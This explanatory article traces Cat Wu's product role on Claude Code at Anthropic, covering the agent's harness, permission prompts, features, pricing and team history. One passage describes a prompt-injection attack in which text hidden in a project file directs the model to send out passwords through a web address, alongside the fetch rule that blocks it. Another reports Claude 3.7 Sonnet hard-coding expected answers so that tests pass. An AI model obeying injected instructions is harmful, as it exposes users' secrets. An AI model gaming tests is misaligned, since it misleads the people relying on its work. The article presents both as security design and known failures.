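# Cat Wu and Claude Code: her time leading the product at Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

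## What Claude Code is and what Cat Wu's job was

Catherine Wu, who goes by Cat, is a product manager and former software engineer. She joined the AI company Anthropic in August 2024. There she led product work on Claude Code, a program that writes and changes software for a user, and later on Cowork, its counterpart for work other than coding. On November 3, 2026, she announced that she had left Anthropic. The next day she announced that she was going to OpenAI, a direct competitor, to manage its core products. *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*, in the Hong Kong business daily 信報, gives the local dates of the two announcements, November 4 and 5.

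Boris Cherny, an engineer, built the first version of Claude Code and went on to lead its engineering team. He and Wu gave several interviews, together and separately, while both worked for Anthropic. Most of what outsiders know about who did what comes from those interviews.

### How the agent works

Claude Code is a coding agent, so it can fix a bug by editing the right file and testing the change. When a chatbot suggests a fix, the user has to paste in the code and test it. On Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast episode from May 2025, Cherny defined the product as Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in the terminal, which is the text window where programmers type commands. It can run commands there, see every file in the current folder, and continue from step to step without waiting for a new instruction each time.

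Suppose an online shop's software has a function that applies discounts, and a test, which is a short piece of code that checks whether the function returns $90 for a $100 order with 10 percent off. The function returns $99.90, so the test fails. A developer opens Claude Code in the project's folder and types, "The discount test is failing. Fix it."

The model cannot act on that sentence by itself. It takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run anything. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, does those things. The harness sends the model the developer's sentence, a list of available tools, and the system prompt, which contains Anthropic's standing instructions for every session. It also sends the project's CLAUDE.md file, if there is one. Developers use this file for things the model would otherwise have to work out each time, such as which command runs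 the tests.

The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for one action, in this case running the test command. Commands can do damage, so the harness pauses and shows a permission prompt with the exact command and a choice to approve or refuse it. Once the developer approves, the harness runs the tests, adds the output ("expected 90, got 99.9") to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

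Next the model requests the file that contains the discount function. By default, Claude Code lets the model read project files without asking the developer, so the harness returns the text immediately. The code subtracts 10/100 from the price instead of subtracting 10/100 *of* the price. The model requests a change to that line. The harness shows the developer the old and new lines, the developer approves, and the harness saves the file. The model requests another test run. The tests pass, and the model writes a short message describing the change. That message contains no tool call, so the harness stops and returns control to the developer. If the developer had refused the edit, the harness would have sent the refusal to the model as the result of that step, and the model would have tried something else. Jobs that take hundreds of steps use the same loop.

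Most of these actions can go through Bash, the command language of the terminal. By the autumn of 2025 the team was relying on Bash more and removing single-purpose tools that it made redundant, according to Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025). Wu explained why editing is an exception in July 2026, in an onstage conversation that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) hosted and transcribed as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. A model can change a file with an ordinary Bash command, but the harness can't reliably distinguish an edit from any other command. When the model uses a separate editing tool, the harness can always detect that a file is about to change and show the developer the comparison to approve.

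Users can adjust how much of the loop they supervise. Cherny recommended to Every that teams keep a shared settings file that approves routine commands in advance and blocks risky ones. For people who want less contact with the agent, he described a setting that runs the tests whenever the model is about to stop and makes it continue if any fail. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) reported that, in the July conversation, Wu remembered reading every permission prompt in the early days, often refusing the action, and asking whether Claude had looked at particular files.

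Cherny told Latent Space that his team could add a new ability to the model through training, build it into the harness (which he called scaffolding), or leave it to whatever workflow users build around the product. The team used the harness to handle long conversations. A model can take in only so much text at once, so a long session eventually has to be shortened. The team tried rewriting old tool calls and cutting old messages, then settled on a simpler method, in which the harness instructs Claude to summarise the conversation so far and continues from the summary.

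The distinction matters for judging Wu's work because her product was the harness and how it was offered to users, while researchers elsewhere in Anthropic train the model. According to AI Engineer, she gradually supervised less closely because of successive generations of models, so some of the improvement users saw in Claude Code came from improvements to the model.

### Wu's career and titles

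Wu studied computer science at Princeton from 2013 to 2017, was an exchange student at ETH Zurich, and built a shared whiteboard app called Scratchwork with fellow students, according to *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI* by the Chinese technology reporter 王 (2026). After about a year in a technical job at YouTube, she moved to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, where she was a product engineer from 2018 to 2020. She then became an engineering manager at Dagster Labs, a start-up that makes software for managing flows of data, and led development of its first commercial product from the idea to the first trial users.

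In October 2021 she moved into venture capital as a partner at Index Ventures. She kept programming, and AI Engineer's speaker biography *Cat Wu* mentions tools she built there to scan the social network X for announcements of new companies and to spot open-source projects that were gaining momentum. She stayed for nearly three years, until August 2024, so the phrase "briefly worked in VC" in Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else* is a little misleading.

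Wu's first job at Anthropic, before Claude Code existed, was on the research product management team. That team collects what customers say about the models, passes it to the researchers, and sees each new model through its launch. She moved to Claude Code after using the internal version heavily and sending Cherny feedback.

Her later titles are harder to date. Latent Space introduced her as Claude Code's product manager in May 2025. The earliest dated use of "Head of Product" for her is in Hiller (2026), *Anthropic PM Reveals How AI Tools Are Reshaping Product Development Cycles*, a summary of one of her articles published on March 19, 2026, so she was promoted at some point in the ten months between. By April 23, 2026, Lenny's Newsletter described her as head of product for both Claude Code and Cowork, while AI Engineer called her head of product for Claude Code and "product lead" for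 Cowork. Anthropic launched Cowork, which Fortune (2026) described as a user-friendly version of Claude Code, in January 2026, so she cannot have been responsible for it as a released product before then. The Chinese news outlet 界面, in *前Claude Code产品负责人宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), also listed Claude Tag, a shared agent that works in a team's Slack channels, among the products she helped develop.

Fortune called Cherny "head of Claude Code", a title easily confused with Wu's separate post as head of product. Every called them both "founding engineers" of Claude Code, which is wrong for Wu by her own account. She told Latent Space that the original team was Cherny and two colleagues, Sid and Ben.

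### What a product manager decides

In most software companies, the product manager decides who a product is for, which of their problems to solve first and when a feature is good enough to release. The product manager often handles pricing too. The engineering lead decides how to build the product, including its structure, which technical risks to take and what standard the code has to meet.

On the Lenny's Newsletter podcast in April 2026, Wu said that a product manager's first duty is to set a clear goal, because a language model can do so many things that a team easily loses sight of whom it is building for (transcribed in StationLM's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else*, 2026). Her example was the permission prompt. The main users are professional developers, who get too many prompts and grow tired of them, so the goal is for developers at large companies to get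 *safely* to zero prompts. That goal rules out many solutions, such as letting users switch the prompts off with no other safeguard. Engineers still have to decide what should replace the prompts. The harness could use a longer list of approved commands, run everything in a sealed-off environment, or check each action automatically before it runs.

She described the rest of the job as mostly releasing features. A product manager sets up a repeatable process for this and makes sure that engineers know when to involve other departments and what to expect from them. *Product development in the agentic era*, Jess Yan's account of the same job on another Anthropic product, calls this work "alignment" (in the office sense, not the AI safety sense). For most of Yan's career, it had filled the week with meetings, status reports and ticket backlogs.

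Roles overlapped on Wu's team. Designers shipped code and engineers made product decisions, according to AI Engineer. Product managers built prototypes and wrote evals, which are repeatable tests of how well a model or product does a given task.

### How Wu and Cherny divided the work

Wu described the split in public at least three times, at intervals of about half a year.

In May 2025 Wu told Latent Space that she managed the product with "a pretty light touch". She said that Cherny and the engineers were strong product thinkers, that most features came from people building what they wished the product had, and that "very little actually is tops down". She saw her role as mainly clearing obstacles and making sure the legal and marketing sides of a release were in order. To make longer-term plans, the whole team met and asked what models would be good at in three months.

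Another of her answers in that interview gives an example of clearing obstacles. Users wanted Claude Code to be able to fetch web pages, and the team worked closely with Anthropic's lawyers on a version that corporate customers could accept. The agent would open an address only if the user had supplied it or if it appeared on a page already fetched that way. Although Wu classed such work as support, turning a legal and commercial concern into a rule about what the harness would do was a product decision.

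Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, put the question to both of them in an interview published on October 29, 2025. Wu answered that Cherny set the technical direction and had been the "product visionary" behind many of the features. She had a supporting role. She handled pricing and packaging, meaning what users pay and which features each plan includes. She also guided features towards release by helping decide which prototypes Anthropic's staff should try, how good a prototype had to be before they got it, and how to explain the result to customers. Wu said the work of bringing Claude Code to more places and services was different because it started from conversations with customers rather than an engineer's idea.

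Cherny disagreed, calling Wu humble and saying that she had a big part in the direction of the product, as did everyone else on the team. He then credited individual engineers with specific features: Sid with the to-do list and sub-agents (extra copies of Claude that take on part of a task), Dixon with hooks (automatic actions at set points in the loop), and Daisy with plugins.

By April 2026 Wu had more departments to bring into line behind the plan. According to StationLM's transcript, they were now marketing, sales, finance and the people who allocate computing capacity. This fits Claude Code's growth into a large business. Cherny was still the tech lead and the visionary who could say what the product should be in three to six months, and Wu worked out how to get there from the current version. But she called the line between their roles "remarkably blurry" and put their agreement at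 "80% mind meld". Beyond that, each drove the matters they cared about more. She gave each of those shares as 20 percent, so the figures add up to 120 percent and are best read as approximate.

These descriptions come from interested parties. Cherny was sitting next to Wu on two of the three occasions, and a product manager has reasons to be generous to engineers in public. Still, she told much the same story when he was absent, and other evidence supports her account of Claude Code's origin. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) traced the product to a side project of Cherny's, and Cherny told the journalist Casey Newton, "I built that."

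The split limits what anyone can credit to Wu. The original idea was Cherny's, and by her account much of the long-range vision was too. Credit for many features belongs to engineers whom Wu and Cherny named. Wu has a good claim to a large part in the pricing and packaging, the release process and the choice of goals, and probably to more than she said, given Cherny's objection. 王 writes that from 2025 Wu and her team set Claude Code's product direction and built its overall framework of features, which goes well beyond anything she claimed for herself. Where no source names the person who made a decision, it is fair to assume that the team made it.

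Other product managers also worked on Claude Code. Wu said on the podcast that Anthropic employed around 30 or 40 product managers in April 2026. Her group handled the core of Claude Code and Cowork. A separate group managed the platform through which outside developers, and Claude Code itself, reach the model. Another worked on growth across all of Anthropic's products, and an enterprise group handled cost controls, access rights and security settings. If a bank adopted Claude Code because it could cap spending and restrict who used it, that was due in good part to the enterprise group's work.

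## Autumn 2024 to June 2025: from internal tool to public release

Anthropic's engineers and researchers used Claude Code daily for months before anyone outside the company could buy it. The fullest account of those months is *The making of Claude Code*, an oral history that Anthropic compiled from its own staff and some early users. Anthropic's *Features* page dates it February 23, 2026, but the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026), which retold it at length in *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？*, gives July 7. On either date, the speakers were recalling a product that had already succeeded, and Anthropic had chosen which speakers to include.

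### The prototype

Anthropic had wanted a coding assistant for years, and in 2022 it built one as an add-on to a code editor. The assistant could chat about code and suggest changes but couldn't open files or run tests. Dawn Drain then spent a long time teaching Claude to write diffs, the lists of deleted and added lines that programmers use to describe a change, while other researchers connected the model to a command line and search tools. This work led to an internal command-line tool named clide. It was slow, and users had to type a long string of commands to make it work, but it could split a question about a whole folder among a hundred copies of a small Claude model and collect the answers.

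Cherny joined Labs, an experimental division of Anthropic, in September 2024. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, had begun assembling it that January after noticing that nobody yet offered a coding agent capable of real work. Early on, Cherny wrote a pull request (a proposed set of code changes submitted for review) by hand, and a colleague, Adam Wolff, told him he should have used clide. Cherny pasted in the description of the problem, and clide produced the entire request, five to ten lines of changes. He had never seen a tool do that. Cherny first planned to build a small code checker, but Mann told him to try something much bigger.

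Cherny then spent about two days building a demo to learn how programs send requests to Claude. He named it Claude CLI, for "command-line interface". When he asked it what music he was listening to, it took a screenshot of Apple Music and read the title. He posted the demo on the company's Slack and got two or three likes. The next day he found a colleague, Robert Boyce, at the office writing code with it.

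Cherny built the prototype, but the idea behind it had several sources. Mann was already looking for a coding agent, and Cherny had already seen from clide what a model could do from the command line. Cherny's comment to Latent Space in May 2025 that there was "no master plan" is a fair description of the demo, but less so of the idea's origins.

Cherny gave the tool to the core team, who began using it daily, and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. *How Claude Code is built* (2025), based on interviews with Cherny, Wu and the engineer Sid Bidasaria, reports that about 20 percent of the engineering staff used it on the first day and 50 percent by the fifth. Cherny told Bloomberg that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

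Staff paid nothing for it, which surely helped, but it didn't suit everyone. Tristan Hume, who worked on performance, needed a tool that could learn as it investigated, because his work involved specialised chips with no public documentation. He found the early version could handle only a narrow range of his tasks.

By October 2024 Cherny was working on almost nothing else, and every week he asked the head of engineering at Labs for more people. Wolff, who became the team's first manager, resisted because he expected a larger team to hold more meetings and overcomplicate its designs. Cherny later conceded that the small team had helped. The project was approved in December. Six or seven people then spent two weeks finishing it, which included building the login process and a way to report problems. Cherny had already added automatic updates, so a user who complained might get a fix within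 minutes.

### How Wu joined

Wu was then working with Anthropic's researchers and used Claude CLI to build a reinforcement learning environment, where a model practises tasks and receives automatic scores. According to 钛媒体's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, which draws on the oral history, she spent tens of hours giving the tool instructions and finished without writing any code herself. 字母榜 wrote both this article and the other retelling, so one does not independently confirm the other.

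The tool of late 2024 could evidently complete a substantial project, but only if someone spent tens of hours steering and correcting it. That person learned in detail where it went wrong. Wu sent Cherny long feedback messages, and he answered quickly, often saying he had already built what she asked for or fixed the bug she had found. Eventually he asked whether she wanted to join.

Wu told the story more casually on Latent Space. She said she had used the tool to analyse data and build charts, and that after a lot of feedback Cherny asked if she wanted to work on it. He corrected her, saying the team had been considering several people for product manager and he had told the manager he wanted her. Neither gave a date. *How Claude Code is built* calls her the "founding product manager".

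Wu also said Anthropic wanted a proper team for the tool, which had begun as a side project, because all the company's researchers were using it by then. She saw it as the company's one way to make them more productive.

### The February 2025 preview

Early testers were lukewarm. Wu recalled in the oral history that people liked the idea but complained about the number of bugs. People at Anthropic also debated whether to release the tool at all, according to *How Claude Code is built*. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version labelled as unfinished, alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alex Isken, in product marketing, named the tool Claude Code.

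The testers' lukewarm response is surprising given how quickly Anthropic's employees took up the tool. One likely reason for the difference is that employees got it free and worked in the same building as the people who could fix it.

After the release, opinion outside Anthropic was split. Austin Ray, an engineer at the financial software company Ramp, decided within five minutes that it would change everything about his work. He went from desk to desk getting colleagues to install it, and he later held weekly feedback meetings with Cherny and Wu. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, asked Claude Code to add data compression to one of Bun's networking features. Its first attempts were poor, but it succeeded after several rounds of correction, and Sumner was impressed enough to change Bun's priorities so that the project would suit Claude Code better. Other people found the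 tool unstable or not yet useful to them. Anthropic picked Ray and Sumner for its own history, so we can't infer from their experiences how common such enthusiasm was.

### A thin program around the model

The team followed a rule that Cherny described to Latent Space as a general product principle at Anthropic, "do the simple thing first." This meant putting as few people as possible on a project until there were signs that users wanted it, and trying the smallest mechanism that might work before designing anything larger. Cherny called Claude Code the thinnest possible wrapper over the model. He estimated that the team rewrote it from scratch every three or four weeks, and said it got simpler each time. Wu said the team simplified it so that the model would receive the user's request in its purest form, without interference from the harness.

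Code search is an example of this rule. In early versions, a separate program indexed the whole codebase in advance and, when the model needed information, retrieved the passages that looked most relevant. The team tried several designs and then dropped the index. The model now runs ordinary text-search commands, reads the results, and searches again if necessary. In the discount example from the previous section, it would search for "discount", open the most likely file, and look up any function names it found there.

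An index goes out of date whenever someone edits the code, and a company has to store it somewhere, which gives attackers another target. Repeated searching avoids both problems, but it takes longer and uses more of the model's output, which costs money. Cherny said it also beat every alternative by a wide margin, although he admitted he was relying mostly on "vibes", with some internal benchmarks.

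#### Why a terminal

Cherny said his team wanted an early-stage product that might become big a year later, as models improved. The team therefore spent no time on a polished interface that a better model might make unnecessary. He acknowledged that a team seeking the widest possible appeal in 2025 would have built something like Cursor or Windsurf, two code editors with built-in AI, and he praised both.

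The terminal also made it easy to combine Claude Code with other programs. Cherny compared it to the small Unix utilities that programmers chain together, each passing its output to the next. A developer with a thousand style violations could start a thousand copies of Claude, each of which would fix one violation and submit a pull request. Someone in Anthropic's finance department fed spreadsheet data into Claude Code and asked questions about the figures. Wu said that customers with hundreds of thousands of tests used its non-interactive mode, which runs with nobody at the keyboard, to find outdated ones. She advised them to begin with one test, then try ten, and study the failures before going further.

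It is unclear how much of this was strategy. Cherny's two-day demo ran in a terminal because a terminal program was quick to build, and a team of six or seven could hardly have built a full editor. In a February 2026 Y Combinator interview, *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he acknowledged that nobody had asked for a command-line tool. The reasons he gave in 2025 are good reasons for keeping the terminal, but the team may have thought of some of them only after choosing it.

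The terminal also made design harder. Terminals differ from one another much as web browsers did in the 1990s, and Cherny said there was little written guidance on designing for them, so the team had to work out its own visual style. A listener who commented on the Latent Space episode questioned what a terminal agent offered people who didn't like terminals, since editors such as Cursor could already run terminal commands. Heavy users could benefit from running many copies at once and chaining them with other tools, but in May 2025 the objection was hard to answer for someone fixing one bug at a time.

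#### Building for the model three months away

One of the hosts said that everybody in AI advises planning for the models of the near future, as Wu's team did, but nobody explains how. Wu answered that the three-month figure was arbitrary, since Anthropic released a model every couple of months. The team relied on the direction of improvement. It expected models to take on more complex tasks with more autonomy, which meant finding the information they needed, finishing every part of a task, and using several tools together.

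Mann described the same approach in the oral history with rough numbers. A team builds something that works 20 or 30 percent of the time and puts up with the failures until the models improve. With the next model it may work 80 percent of the time, and with the one after that, more than 90. This approach depended on Anthropic's researchers as much as on the product, and how far ahead to plan was never fixed. By February 2026 Cherny was telling Y Combinator that Anthropic built for the model six months ahead.

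### Where a feature belongs

The team could put a new ability in the model, the harness or the user's own workflow, and leaving it to the workflow took the least work. Cherny's example was running many sessions side by side. Programmers could already do that with tmux, which divides a terminal into several windows, so the team did not need to build another tool.

Memory was a harder case. Suppose the online shop stores its prices in cents, and the developer is tired of explaining this at the start of each session. A sophisticated system would save the fact in a database and retrieve it when relevant. Cherny said the team had many ideas of this kind, drawn from research papers and other companies' products. The team settled on CLAUDE.md, the plain text file that the harness reads automatically. The developer adds a line saying that prices are in cents, and Claude sees it in every session.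 A CLAUDE.md file can sit in the project's main folder, a subfolder, or the user's home folder, so some notes can apply to one part of a project and others to everything the user does.

Anyone can open a text file to see and correct what Claude has been told. But the whole file is loaded into every conversation, so a long one takes up space even when most of it is irrelevant. It also contains only what someone thought to write down. Wu acknowledged that Claude didn't remember earlier sessions. She advised having it write the state of the work to a separate document, then telling it to read that document in the next session. Some users had Claude keep a logbook of everything it did, and it gradually learned from this how their team worked. Wu liked the idea but wasn't ready to ship it. She said that writing such a feature was easy, but tuning it to work well for a broad audience took far longer.

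Before he joined Anthropic, Cherny would have favoured a structured store of linked facts. He later came to think that a good enough model would organise its own knowledge given the right tools, and that anything elaborate the team built in the meantime would become redundant.

In long conversations, users ran into the model's limit on text in the middle of a job. The solution was to ask Claude for a summary. Cherny built this into the harness because the model could not yet rewrite its own memory in this way, and because users shouldn't have to install something extra to keep working. Soon after launch the team made the summaries automatic. Wu said the aim was for users to feel as if the conversation had no limit.

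Repeated summarizing could lose a developer's instructions. If the developer's first message said not to rename any functions, the first summary would probably keep that instruction. The next summary would condense the first along with everything that had happened since, and by the third the instruction might be gone. Wu herself said that after several rounds the user's original intent was less strongly present and the model might forget part of what it had been told. She hoped for models that could make good use of much longer texts. The simple mechanism left the hard part to the model, and the model of early 2025 could not yet do it well enough.

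### Fetching web pages and accepting edits

When Latent Space asked for the main additions since launch, Wu began with web fetching, which many users had requested. She said Claude Code could fetch only addresses that came from the user or from a page it had already fetched, so that companies could feel secure letting their developers keep using it.

For example, an attacker might hide a sentence in a project file from an outside source, telling the model to find the project's passwords and open a web address with the passwords added to the end. If the model follows the instruction, the owner of that address can read the passwords in the server's records. Under the rule, the harness blocks the request because neither the user nor any fetched page has provided that address. The protection is partial, because a page written by an attacker can contain links the attacker chose, and terminal commands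 can also reach the internet, so the permission prompt for commands still matters.

Wu also singled out a new setting that accepted edits automatically. It met a request from many users, who had come to trust Claude Code and wanted it to edit files and run tests by itself and come back to them later. Cherny turned it on with Shift+Tab when Claude was writing tests for him and could keep going until they passed.

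He considered commands riskier than edits. An edit is usually easy to reverse, so the main worry is losing time if the model goes in the wrong direction and nobody notices for ten minutes. A command can delete every file on the computer. Anthropic trains the model not to do that, but he still wanted a person to watch commands because the model doesn't behave the same way every time. Wu similarly considered reading files, editing them and running tests to be probably the three safest actions.

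With automatic acceptance, the user consents to edits in advance and nothing checks each one as it is made (automated checks that could do so came in 2026). Cherny described an attack in which a fetched web page leads the model to write malicious code into a project. A user who approves each edit has a chance to catch it then, but a user who has turned on automatic acceptance has to catch it later, when someone reviews the finished code.

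### The cost, and who wrote the code

In May 2025 Wu put the cost of Claude Code at about $6 a day per active user. One of the hosts, a heavy Cursor user, objected that the same amount of work would cost him much more in Claude Code, and said people are taken aback when a single task costs them 20 cents. Cursor cost $20 a month. Using Claude Code on 20 working days at $6 a day would cost $120, six times as much, so Wu understated the difference when she called the cost "a bit higher". Cherny said that a few people at Anthropic ran up far larger bills, of thousands of dollars a day, through automation, though most did not.

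Wu replied that Claude Code was meant to give users the smartest work the model could do. The team cared about cost mainly because higher cost went with slower work, and she agreed that it should do more to show people what they were spending. Cherny rejected the framing and said buyers should look at the return, because engineers are expensive and a tool that makes one 50 or 70 percent more productive is worth a lot.

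For an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month, the extra $100 over Cursor pays for itself if Claude Code adds even 1 percent more output than Cursor does. This calculation supports his case, but he had no measurement showing that Claude Code produced that gain. When the hosts asked for a credible productivity figure, he said the team was working on one. He guessed that Claude Code had doubled his own output and multiplied that of some colleagues by ten, while people who used it only to describe their changes might have gained 10 percent. Wu wanted to measure how quickly a change went from first draft to finished code, and how many features engineers built that they would otherwise have skipped. The salary calculation also doesn't apply to students or hobbyists, who pay for the tool themselves and earn no money from using it.

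Users also complained that the price was unpredictable. Wu said that paying by use had been the most popular arrangement so far and let people try the product without a commitment. Its popularity is weak evidence of what users preferred, since Claude Code had no subscription of its own at the time. Wu knew that regular users wanted a steady price, and said the team was still deciding.

The hosts also asked how much of Claude Code had been written by Claude Code. The first answer was close to 80 percent, and Cherny then said 80 to 90. Usually Claude wrote the first version and a person stepped in if it wasn't good enough. Cherny did some work himself, such as intricate changes to how the program organised its data, because doing it was easier than explaining it. The night before the February launch, he had Claude write a new library for displaying formatted text in a terminal because he wasn't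 satisfied with any of the existing ones. It took one or two prompts.

These were estimates made in conversation, and nobody said how they were counting. Cherny recalled in a 2026 interview with Y Combinator that the model was writing perhaps 10 percent of his code at launch, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Inside Claude Code* (2026). He gave the higher figure only about three months after launch. The two numbers may measure different things, since one covers his own work and the other covers a whole program that the team kept rewriting with Claude's help. One of them may also be wrong. Neither is reliable enough to show how quickly Claude's share of the code grew.

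Wu immediately qualified the 80 percent figure, saying there was a lot of human code review. She said that whoever merged the code was responsible for its quality, no matter what had written it. Cherny added that Anthropic still required a person to review changes, and connected this requirement to the company's safety levels for its models.

### The May 2025 release

People had good reason to check Claude's work. Wu described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as very persistent and too literal, pursuing the stated goal so hard that it could miss what the user obviously meant. Cherny gave the example that, when asked to make a test pass, the model might write the expected answer straight into the code. In the online shop, that would be a discount function that returns $90 for every order, which would pass the test but lose the shop money. Wu saw an advantage in having most of Anthropic's researchers use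 Claude Code every day, because they ran into such failures themselves, which made it easier to target them when training the next model.

In May 2025, according to 字母榜, Anthropic moved Claude Code from preview to general release and connected it to code editors and to GitHub, where many teams store and review their code. The company released Claude 4 the same month, and people in the oral history remember the new model as the turning point. In their account, product design could achieve only so much until the model was good enough. The bet on future models had succeeded within about three months of the launch, though Anthropic sells models and so has an interest in telling the story that way.

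The programmer Thariq Shihipar tried Claude Code around then, after a friend messaged him insisting that he do so. According to 钛媒体, he was so impressed that he decided he wanted to work at Anthropic, and he later became one of the product's core engineers.

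## July 2025 to February 2026: two weeks at Cursor, then growth beyond the terminal

Less than two months after Claude Code's general release, Cherny and Wu left Anthropic for a competitor. On July 1, 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, had hired Cherny as chief architect and head of engineering and Wu as head of product. Investing.com relayed the news that day in *Anysphere hires Anthropic’s Claude Code leaders amid AI talent race* (2025), which pointed out that Cursor relied on Anthropic. Anysphere was therefore a customer of Anthropic as well as a competitor to Claude Code.

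They stayed about two weeks. By July 16, Mascarenhas (2025), also writing for The Information, had reported in *Sources* that both were back at Anthropic.

Cherny gave his reasons in *Head of Claude Code*, a Lenny's Newsletter podcast interview from February 2026. He had admired both Cursor's team and its product, which he was still using for most of his own code in May 2025. Once there, he realised that he missed Anthropic's mission, which he described as all about safety. Building a good product, however exciting, didn't make up for that.

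This explanation is plausible, but it came from an Anthropic employee promoting an Anthropic product, and he didn't mention the terms of his return. He spoke only for himself, and the subject didn't come up when he and Wu talked to Every in October 2025, so giving Wu the same motive would be a guess. The dates alone also don't show that Anthropic won her back with a promotion. Anysphere had made her head of product, and she held that title at Anthropic by March 2026, but Anthropic could have promoted her at any time in those eight months.

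### New places to run the agent

When Wu and Cherny returned, Claude Code was still mainly a terminal program, with links to code editors and GitHub. Over the next seven months, Anthropic offered the same agent in an editor panel, a web browser, a phone app and a desktop app. Wu says this expansion started with customers, so she probably had more influence on it than on the original terminal program. But Anthropic's announcements don't credit her or anyone else on the team.

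Claude Code expanded first into the code editor. On September 29, 2025, Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* introduced a test version of an extension for VS Code, a widely used editor. Its side panel showed Claude's changes line by line as Claude made them. With the earlier editor connection, users still worked mostly in the terminal, and even some engineers were uncomfortable working there all day, according to Every. The extension gave users ordinary buttons and windows.

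The same announcement introduced checkpoints, for users who wanted to hand over larger jobs and still be able to undo them. Claude Code now saved the state of the code before each change it made, and a user could press Esc twice to restore the code, the conversation or both. But checkpoints covered only Claude's own edits. If Claude ran a terminal command that deleted the online shop's price list, rewinding would not bring the list back, so Anthropic advised people to keep using version control, the standard system for storing past versions of code.

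Longer jobs were also a problem because the agent stopped when the laptop closed. Cherny told Every that he had visited customers whose employees walked around the office with their laptops open to keep Claude Code running. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025), dated October 20, introduced a version that ran on Anthropic's computers. A developer could connect a GitHub project in the browser, describe a task and leave it to run. Several tasks could run at once, and each ended in a pull request. Anthropic also put an early version in its iPhone app.

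Each web session ran in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the internet. Users could choose which sites the agent could reach, for example to download packages needed to run tests. The sandbox reduced the harm a misled agent could do, because the agent no longer had access to the developer's whole computer.

Anthropic was catching up with competitors when it released the web version. Willison (2025), in *Claude Code for web*, called it Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's Codex Cloud and Google's Jules and said its form was "very similar" to theirs, although he had promising results from a weekend of early access. VentureBeat's *Claude Code comes to web and mobile* reported that Codex had reached the web and phones in mid-September. Web sessions counted towards the same usage limits as the terminal, so running several tasks in parallel used up a subscriber's allowance faster.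 Anthropic first called the web version a research preview, and had made it generally available as "cloud sessions" by September 23, 2026.

The desktop version is harder to date. When Cherny told Every in October 2025 where people could use Claude Code, he did not mention a desktop version. By February 2026 he was describing a code tab, running the same agent, beside the chat in Claude's desktop app. Users could run many sessions side by side without learning to manage terminal windows, and Anthropic's designers preferred the desktop version for their own coding. Cherny said he now did about a third of his coding in the terminal, a third in the desktop app and a third on his phone.

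### Subagents, plugins and skills

Other additions changed what the agent could do wherever it ran. Subagents are extra copies of Claude that each take on part of a job in a separate conversation. In its September announcement, Anthropic listed them among the product's latest features and gave the example of a subagent building an application's server side while the main agent builds the part users see.

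Subagents have benefits besides speed. In Every's *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2025), the transcript of the October interview, Cherny said their value came from using separate conversations that don't share context. In his code review command, for example, one subagent checks a change against the project's CLAUDE.md file, another reads the history of the code, and another looks for obvious bugs. Together they report many problems that aren't real. The command then starts about five more subagents that only test those reports, without seeing the reasoning behind them. He said this caught the real issues and dropped the false ones, but he gave no error rates.

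Cherny said a growing number of Anthropic employees were spending more than $1,000 a month on Claude Code, commonly to move a large codebase from one framework to another. The main agent would write a long list of files to convert and give them to subagents ten at a time.

By then, enthusiastic users had built elaborate setups that their colleagues couldn't easily copy. Anthropic responded in October 2025 with plugins, which *Customize Claude Code with plugins* described as a lightweight way to package and share these setups. A plugin can contain subagents, hooks, saved commands and connections to outside services. A new employee at the online shop could install the team's whole setup with one command. Turning it off when it wasn't needed also shortened the system prompt.

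The harness loads all of CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, including instructions the task doesn't need. Skills addressed this weakness. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files for one kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills*, published on October 16, Claude scans the available skills and loads one only when it matches the task. The shop could keep ten pages on its refund procedure in a skill without them taking up space while Claude fixed the discount function.

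Skills also worked in Anthropic's chat apps and for outside developers building on its models. On December 18, Anthropic published the format as an open standard so that people could use their skills with other companies' agents (*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). Barry Zhang of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), said that skills grew out of a prototype he had built to show that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent, so the idea did not come from Wu.

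### Taking features out

The team also removed features, which it called "unshipping". Cherny told Every that Claude Code had about a dozen tools in the autumn of 2025 and that the team added or removed some most weeks. It had just removed the LS tool, which listed the files in a folder.

Bash has its own command for listing files, but the team had needed a separate tool to enforce permissions. Suppose the online shop has a folder of customer records that the developer's settings forbid Claude to read. When the model uses the dedicated tool to list a folder, the harness can easily compare the folder's name with the forbidden ones. But a Bash command can refer to the same folder in many ways, and for a time the harness could not apply the rule to such commands consistently. Once the team solved this, the model could safely list files through Bash, and the team no longer needed the separate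 tool.

This removal depended on a better harness rather than a smarter model. It left the model with one fewer option and a little less text to read in every conversation. The team kept a separate search tool because it could show results more neatly and enforce permissions more efficiently.

Better models allowed other cuts. The day before the interview, Cherny had deleted about 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) from the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 had needed those instructions, but the newer Sonnet 4.5 did not.

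Wu was comfortable with this kind of waste. She said the team would build most things that improved Claude Code even if it had to remove them three months later, and that she hoped it would have to. Making the product work as well as possible with Anthropic's strongest model was a higher priority for her than making it work well with smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026 Cherny said on Lightcone (2026), Y Combinator's podcast, that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier.

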